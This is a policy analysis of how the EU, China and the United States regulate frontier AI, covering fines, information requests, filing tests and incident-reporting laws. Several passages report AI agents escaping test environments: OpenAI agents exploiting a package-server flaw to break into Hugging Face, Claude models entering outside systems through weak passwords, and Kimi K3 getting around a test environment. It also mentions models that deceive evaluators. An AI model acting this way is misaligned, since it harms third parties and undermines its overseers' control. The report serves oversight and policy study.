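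Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, that maximum is 30% of turnover, though the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount.

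The same maximum fine applies to a provider that refuses to give information, misleads the AI Office or obstructs an evaluation. As *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* notes, such a provider risks a fine even if it has met all its other duties. A company hiding a serious problem therefore cannot count on a smaller fine if it refuses to answer.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's unredacted evidence if they keep it confidential. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, although investigative steps interrupt that period. The provider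 can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information under Article 91 within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday, which is probably the date of the announcement. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend and that the Commission confirmed them on 1 September.

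One of the two sets of requests concerned safety and security, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. It covered protection against attackers and staff, the use of outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office also asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

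The other set of requests concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that these requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. AFP gives that figure as the total number of companies that received either set, so the exact size of each group is unclear.

The Commission did not question every provider. Virkkunen explained it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. A company that cooperated early could therefore avoid a formal request, at least in the first round.

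Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". EU authorities often distinguish a simple request from one made by formal decision. Mondaq explains that under the AI Act's rules for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company does not have to answer a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading answer.

The rules for general-purpose models seem to be stricter. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request and makes no exception for simple requests. Mondaq calls the August requests legally binding, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing one. Until a court rules on the question, the best reading is that the requests were simple in form but providers had to answer them.

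### What OpenAI had to report about Hugging Face

The hardest case so far began on 9 July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that an agent found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment. The agent used the flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), more than 700 agents were involved. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

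Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or pages that required no login.

Article 55 required OpenAI to report serious incidents, but the break-in was not obviously one. The Act defines them by harms such as deaths and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, without mentioning hacking. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, does include serious cybersecurity breaches, so it gives the clearer basis for a duty to report.

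OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report of August 2026. Under the Code's five-day deadline, the initial report was due by 25 July, or earlier if OpenAI had reason to suspect its models before 20 July.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. That does not prove that OpenAI broke the rules, since a company can publish news of an incident before its reporting deadline expires. In November Virkkunen told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, ECO reported. But she said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The public record does not show when the AI Office received a report on Hugging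 Face, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

Incident reporting depends on companies noticing their own incidents. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does little if the company isn't watching its agents closely. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it reviewed old test runs.

### From voluntary answers to a possible formal case

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents about the incidents voluntarily. According to Constantin's account, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Five days earlier, Virkkunen had called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss the loss of control over AI models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*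 reports that she told the experts that models from Google DeepMind and Meta, and organisations that evaluate models, had also been involved in such incidents.

According to Uuk, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic another set of questions on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and where they had affected the EU. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

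In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced that either company broke the Act, and it has not fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

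### Whether the Act covers a model under test

A formal case would have to address Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

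This reading makes sense as policy, since the exemption exists to protect research that stays in the laboratory. But the text supports it less clearly, because the duties depend on a company supplying a model in the course of business, and an escaped model can affect the market without anyone having supplied it.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", but an accidental escape fits the Act's definition of such testing badly, so this route may be harder for the Commission than it looks. That definition requires a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out outside the laboratory to collect reliable data. The agents did act in the real world when they reached Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI intended its test to stay isolated.

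A third argument is that OpenAI did not prepare adequately for the test. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen that the test environment might fail, which may be easier than showing that the escape itself put a model on the market. Arab48 reported Virkkunen's position that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, which supports this argument.

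Even this argument may fail for a model that was not yet on the market, because OpenAI could reply that it had not legally become that model's provider. The Commission's case would be much stronger for any model in the test that was already on sale in the EU, because the exemption covers only testing before release.

OpenAI's duties had applied since August 2025, but the power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026, more than three weeks after the escape. OpenAI could also argue, then, that the Commission cannot punish a failure that had ended before that date. A failure that continued into August, such as an incomplete incident report that OpenAI never corrected, would be easier to fine. So would a misleading answer to one of the later requests, whatever the courts decide about the test itself.

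### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to these two teams, the teams would have 110 people combined. A report by the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

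According to Lawfare, the AI Office had fewer staff to draw on than the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act and lacked that team's years of experience in competition cases. It has had to build up its expertise while the models were changing. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and gets support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

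The Scientific Panel adds expertise that would be hard to hire. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the Code. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists specialists in model evaluation, cyberattacks and compute measurement. But most members work at universities, and they serve in a personal capacity, so they cannot replace full-time inspectors.

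The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, which helps because few independent organisations can test frontier models. When it chooses an expert, it must consider any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This sensibly guards against conflicts of interest, but it may disadvantage the most experienced evaluators, since developers are the main customers for such tests.

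With enough staff and access, the AI Office could check a provider's evaluation results fairly well. It could repeat a test on the same version of the model, use different prompts, and remove safeguards that hide dangerous abilities. Officials could then reproduce, for example, the provider's published score for help with biological weapons.

Training compute is much harder to check from the model alone. Take the model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Officials with access to the finished model could count its parameters, but not the tokens. If the developer falsely claimed to have used only 4 trillion tokens, the standard formula would give:

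6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just below the EU threshold, although the true figure is 3.6 × 10²⁵. To expose the lie, the AI Office would need training logs, chip records or invoices from a cloud company. It can demand these from the provider under Article 91, but it would have to know enough about large training runs to notice missing or altered records. The office would have reason to investigate if a model performed far better than others with the same claimed compute, though better algorithms could also explain the difference.

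The November open letter to EU leaders calls for checks of this kind. The Commission already has the legal power to start them, but as of early December 2026 it had not announced any evaluation under Article 92.

### Dialogue, full enforcement and Washington

The Commission has preferred to begin with talks. It reports that during the year before it could impose fines, the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they assess and reduce risk. Mätzler, who saw this from the providers' side, calls the approach very cooperative. When the new powers took effect, an official told Soares that the Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue".

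Dialogue can help a small office learn more, because engineers who explain their work willingly can tell it more than lawyers who answer only the exact question asked. Companies may also report problems earlier if they don't expect a fine each time. But dialogue works only while companies have a reason to be open. The voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic did not satisfy the AI Office, and it needed its formal powers within three months of receiving those powers.

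Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably influence enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few developers of the most capable models and to look at biological and loss-of-control risks before a visible accident occurred. The November letter went further, calling for the full range of measures, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines.

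By this standard the record is mixed. The Commission quickly used its powers to request information and then asked harder questions, but four months after enforcement began it had not publicly gone beyond Article 91. A fine or a withdrawal order would have been premature, since the Commission must first gather evidence and hear the provider. The lack of any announced evaluation is harder to excuse, because officials can test a model without first proving an infringement, and they would learn things they cannot learn from a questionnaire.

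Enforcement can also strain relations with the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large technology companies, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". That fine was nearly 50% larger than the €600 million maximum in the worked example. Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions further.

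The Commission can answer that its rules apply to every provider on the EU market and that it also sent requests to Chinese companies. Virkkunen has pointed out that several American states are investigating too, which makes it harder to present an EU inquiry as an attack on American business. But most leading developers are American, so even neutral enforcement will mainly affect American companies.

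No published report shows that American pressure has delayed or softened a decision under the AI Act. The pressure could still affect which measures the Commission chooses, because an official who expects retaliation for a fine may settle for binding commitments instead. It may have eased a little in November 2026, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that the EU now hopes to revive talks on global AI rules, which Virkkunen is pursuing through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

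## China's filing requirement before public launch

China comes closer than the EU to a general licence for AI services. An EU provider can release a model on the day it submits its safety report, but a company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public has to satisfy officials first. This requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; translation in the AGORA database), which seven government departments issued in July of that year and which took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public.

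### Who has to file

Providers must file if they offer a service to the public, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections could therefore use it in-house for years without filing. The provider of a public chatbot built on a model a hundred times smaller would have to file, even though that model would be far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

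Selling access through an API counts as providing a service. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the measures do not mention posting a model's parameters for download. A company that only posts the parameters may not need to file, but anyone who builds a public chatbot on them does. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have it blocked.

### Two procedures under one name

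The filing system is older than ChatGPT. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) traces it to March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in video feeds and online shops. Those rules require providers to file within ten working days after a service starts. The 2023 measures refer back to those rules, so on paper a company could file for a chatbot that is already running.

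Practice is much stricter. Bit Wise's pseudonymous article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, describes a second procedure that officials added for generative AI. The original algorithm filing is largely a formality. According to the Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the company submits a signed pledge, an account of how it manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment and the text for the public record.

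For the second procedure, usually called large-model filing, the company submits a longer set of documents to the CAC's provincial office. These include a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also creates accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If the officials dislike its answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The provincial office passes the documents to the national CAC, which publishes the service's filing number once it approves the filing.

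The lawyers disagreed about who does the testing. Some told Bit Wise that provincial offices run their own tests, others that those offices only forward documents, and some that the CAC hires outside testers. Practice may differ between provinces and has probably changed since 2024.

Products that call a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter procedure, so officials don't have to repeat the full review for every product built on the same model. For example, a travel company that builds a booking assistant on Alibaba's Qwen registers the assistant with the local authority.

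### The test questions and pass marks

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, tells companies how to carry out the security assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and companies including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. The "T" means that the standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction describes it as support for filing and registration. The translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) sets out 31 risks:

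- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical advice

The company writes its own bank of questions on these risks and updates it at least monthly. People and software then check samples of the model's answers:

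| What the company tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything political. It uses questions the model should answer, which must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as subjects such as gender and health. The model can refuse no more than 15 questions in a sample of 300.

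A company must also check its training data. It must reject a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of a 4,000-item sample must pass a manual check, and at least 98% of a sample containing a tenth of the data must pass an automated check.

Because the 90% pass mark is an average, a model can pass despite a serious weakness in one area. The question bank needs only 50 questions on each kind of discrimination or violation of socialist values. In a bank of 2,000, a model that failed all 50 on one risk and passed everything else would score 97.5%. The standard also has no category for loss of control or for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, although some weapons questions might fall under promoting terrorism or violence.

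CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The officials' own tests are harder to judge, since the CAC does not publish them. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the main concern.

### How many services have filed

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and local authorities had registered another 955 applications, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The earlier figures below come from the same article and from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2024 totals are calculated from the 2025 additions.

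| End of | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filing sped up during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives 48 new filings for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert gives 72 for March and April. In September and October there were 133, or more than two a day. These figures count services, and the number of models or companies behind them may differ.

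City officials in Beijing, which had 216 filed models by February 2026, say they have cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Some companies may wait much longer. Apple's Chinese subsidiary completed its filing for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones, on 8 July 2026 (etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026)). The filing number contains what looks like a date, 16 June 2025, and if Apple applied then, it waited nearly 13 months.

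### Refusals and removals

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so the refusal rate is unknown. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can keep adjusting its model and trying again. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China and found that about 45% had filed successfully. The CAC had not necessarily refused the rest, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them.

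On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, the operator of a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services without the necessary permits, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign that targeted unfiled models, among other things. By June that year, platforms working under the CAC's Shanghai office had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline for breaking the rules, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The 2025 and 2026 figures include other violations, so they do not show how many services had skipped filing.

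Officials keep supervising services after launch. Under Article 21, they can order a provider to correct a violation and, if it refuses or the case is serious, to suspend the service. Under rules the CAC issued in September 2025, most companies must report a major cybersecurity incident to its provincial office within four hours, whereas the EU's Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A separate guide for generative AI also treats serious violations of socialist core values as security incidents, which the provider must report immediately if, for example, they affect more than 10,000 users.

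### Whether filing is really a licence

Scholars disagree about how closely the filing requirement resembles a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, has written that many companies now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan describes a process much closer to licensing, in which officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. They may partly disagree because there are two procedures, and Zhang's description better fits the easier one.

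Sheehan's description is more convincing for a public chatbot. The company has to show a working model to officials, who can keep it off the market by declining the filing. The applicant bears the burden of proof, as it would under a licence.

Filing is legally distinct from a permit, though. Article 23 of the measures deals separately with services that need an administrative permit. The measures themselves list no grounds on which the CAC may reject a filing and set no deadline for its decision. A company whose application has stalled may therefore have no refusal to challenge and may not know which answers to fix. An EU provider whose arguments about classification fail at least gets a draft decision and a hearing. American export licences, including the one imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026, also leave much to officials, who decide case by case.

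### A large industry under review

The Chinese AI industry has grown quickly under these rules. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by mid-2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国生成式AI用户突破7亿人 普及率超过五成* (2026). AI companies raised about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 82% more than in the whole of 2025, according to etnet's *中國生成式人工智能用戶規模突破7億人，普及率超50%* (2026). This is good evidence that an AI industry can grow under a system of review before launch.

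It is weaker evidence that review puts little burden on companies. China also blocks foreign services, which protects its own companies from some competitors, and nobody knows how fast the industry would have grown without the filing requirement. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may turn to business customers or launch abroad first to avoid the wait. In 2024 a lawyer reported that the regulator, the CAC, was struggling with the number of filings and considering full review only for riskier models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs.

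The number of filings is also a poor guide to how many models a government could review for severe risks. A few staff with test accounts can ask a chatbot a thousand questions about politics and discrimination fairly quickly. Testing whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon requires specialists, and the EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most of its evaluations. But an authority that reviewed only the most capable models would have far fewer to examine, since Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 above the EU threshold.

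### Moves towards testing for severe risks

Chinese regulators have treated loss of control as a serious risk in official documents since 2024. A safety framework published that September under the CAC's guidance warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Arab48 reports that the version of 14 September 2026 warns of models that deceive evaluators and hide their abilities.

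These frameworks do not make companies test for such risks before launch. The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that the latest one imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, and that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users (The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). It also found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. The companies may have run other tests privately or shown them to the CAC, so this figure is a better measure of disclosure than of safety.

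The standard's tests could easily miss two problems found in Kimi models, which are made by the Chinese developer Moonshot. In August 2026 Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers also got Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, and Moonshot began a review, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. The standard's tests never put the model in an environment it could escape from, and they don't require any questions about biological weapons.

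Several newer measures go further, but each covers only part of the gap. Draft ethics rules from August 2025 would require a second review by experts for some research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making, which the filing system leaves out. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that will test models for defects such as data leaks and false statements, which are less severe than the risks in the safety frameworks.

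The most important change may be a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which China has begun to draft. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, expects it to be the first of its kind, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree about AI's risks and differ more in how they describe and rank them. Yang, Li and colleagues at Renmin University's law school are more favourable to the Chinese approach in *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* (2026). They call it a middle road between weak American and strict European regulation, giving equal weight to development and safety.

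That description fits China's control of content poorly, since neither the EU nor the United States requires chatbots to pass a political test before launch. On severe risks, China currently requires less of developers than the EU does. But the CAC already reviews public services before they launch and can hold them back, so it could probably add tests for dangerous abilities without building a new approval system. It would still need people who can run those tests, and the review would still not cover models that developers use only in-house.

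## American reporting and registration laws, and the bills that build on them

The United States has no federal review of AI models before launch and no federal statute like the AI Act. Its binding rules come from a few states, which require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and several bills in Congress would build on those state laws. American rules cover fewer models than the EU's because most of them start at 10²⁶ FLOP. They would apply to the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections only if its developer trained it on far more text, for instance 50 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion:

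6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

### The order of October 2023

President Biden's executive order was the first federal rule to use the 10²⁶ threshold. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department what training runs they had under way or planned, who held the model's parameters, how they protected the parameters from theft, and how the model performed in their safety tests.

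Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster performs 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Officials could therefore learn who was able to train a covered model, even if no one had yet reported training one.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Because the duty came from an executive order, he could end it without a vote in Congress.

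### California's frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning covered companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

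SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, describing its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also publish a framework explaining how it finds such risks, protects its models' parameters and decides whether to release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The federal bills use the same figures.

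Developers post the frameworks on their own websites, but they send two kinds of report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, large developers normally send a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

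Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the loss of control alone would not have required a report. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

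Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, against a maximum of 3% in the EU. The more useful part of the law may be that a company violates it by breaking its own framework, so the state can enforce what used to be a voluntary promise. But this also gives companies a reason to promise little, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

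### New York's registration and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties begin in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue tests as California and also requires developers to publish a framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

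Unlike California, New York also requires registration. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the new office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its owners and the people officials should contact. The office does not judge whether the company's models are safe before accepting the statement. A developer that operates without a current statement faces a daily penalty until it files one.

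The result is a register of companies, which is much less than the national register of models that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023. New York's statement will list a laboratory's owners and whom to contact when something goes wrong, but officials will have to read the laboratory's other reports to learn what it has built.

Publishing a framework does not show that a company follows it. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could discover, for example, that staff skipped a biological weapons test the company had promised in its framework. Judging whether the promised tests were good enough is harder, because there is no agreed standard to compare them with.

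### A national register in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put all these instruments into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Its duties increase with the size of the company, measured over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
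|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | A public report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Registration, a published framework, an annual audit, and regular reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

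Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says the bill affects only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaves startups alone, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to register or publish a framework, even if it had the most capable model in the country.

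A second weakness is that officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds every two years and take better algorithms into account. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, training a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years. A developer could then build a model as capable as today's covered ones without having any obligations under the Act.

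To register, a large developer would file a disclosure statement much like New York's with the Under Secretary. The statement would give the company's names and addresses and three points of contact. A privately held company would also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company would name only owners of 50% or more. The company would renew the statement every year and pay a fee, and the Under Secretary would publish the list of registered developers. The registration provisions give the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting a complete statement.

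Registration would apply to development as well as release, so it would cover models that the EU's rules may miss because they are not yet on the market. A newly qualified company would have 90 days to file. Training the larger version of the worked model on its developer's 16,000 chips would take about 217 days, so a company that qualified by starting that run would have to register before the run was half finished.

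A developer that operated without a current statement would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is a small penalty for a company that must have spent $1 billion to qualify. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which matters more because a judge could order an unregistered company to comply.

The bill defines an incident more broadly than California's law does, because losing control of a model would count even if nobody were hurt. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face would have been due by 23 July, two days before the deadline in the EU's Code.

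### Licensing the evaluator instead of the model

The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators rather than developers. A very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary. An applicant for the licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for measuring risk, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The burden of proof would be on the applicant, as in other licensing systems.

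The evaluator would judge whether the developer reduces its risks to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is public, whereas the EU's Code lets each company write its own criteria. I doubt that evaluators could apply the bill's standard consistently, because they would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic, and the bill provides no common unit. The bill also sets no upper limit on risk, so a model with very large benefits could pass with a risk that most people would refuse.

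At least every six months, the evaluator would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the evaluator another 7 to state whether the fixes were adequate. The developer would also publish the report with sensitive material removed. If the evaluator found the fixes inadequate, the model could stay on sale unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

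An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, which they need because the company they assess is also their client. The bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without that protection, few firms might accept work in which one mistake could cost billions, but it also means victims could not recover anything from an evaluator that was merely careless.

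There may also be too few evaluators. The duty to hire one would begin a year after the first evaluator able to take a client is licensed, so it would never begin if none qualified. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many evaluators exist and how independent they are.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses the same casualty and damage figures as California, again for a single incident. The danger must come from one of three causes:

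- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

If a licensed evaluator concluded on 1 March that a model can guide novices through making a dangerous virus, the evaluator would have to tell the Secretary by 4 March. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could issue a provisional order at once if there were no time. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

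The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. If it ignored the order, it could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Unlike a licensing authority, the government would have to show that the model is dangerous, though it could stop the model before doing so.

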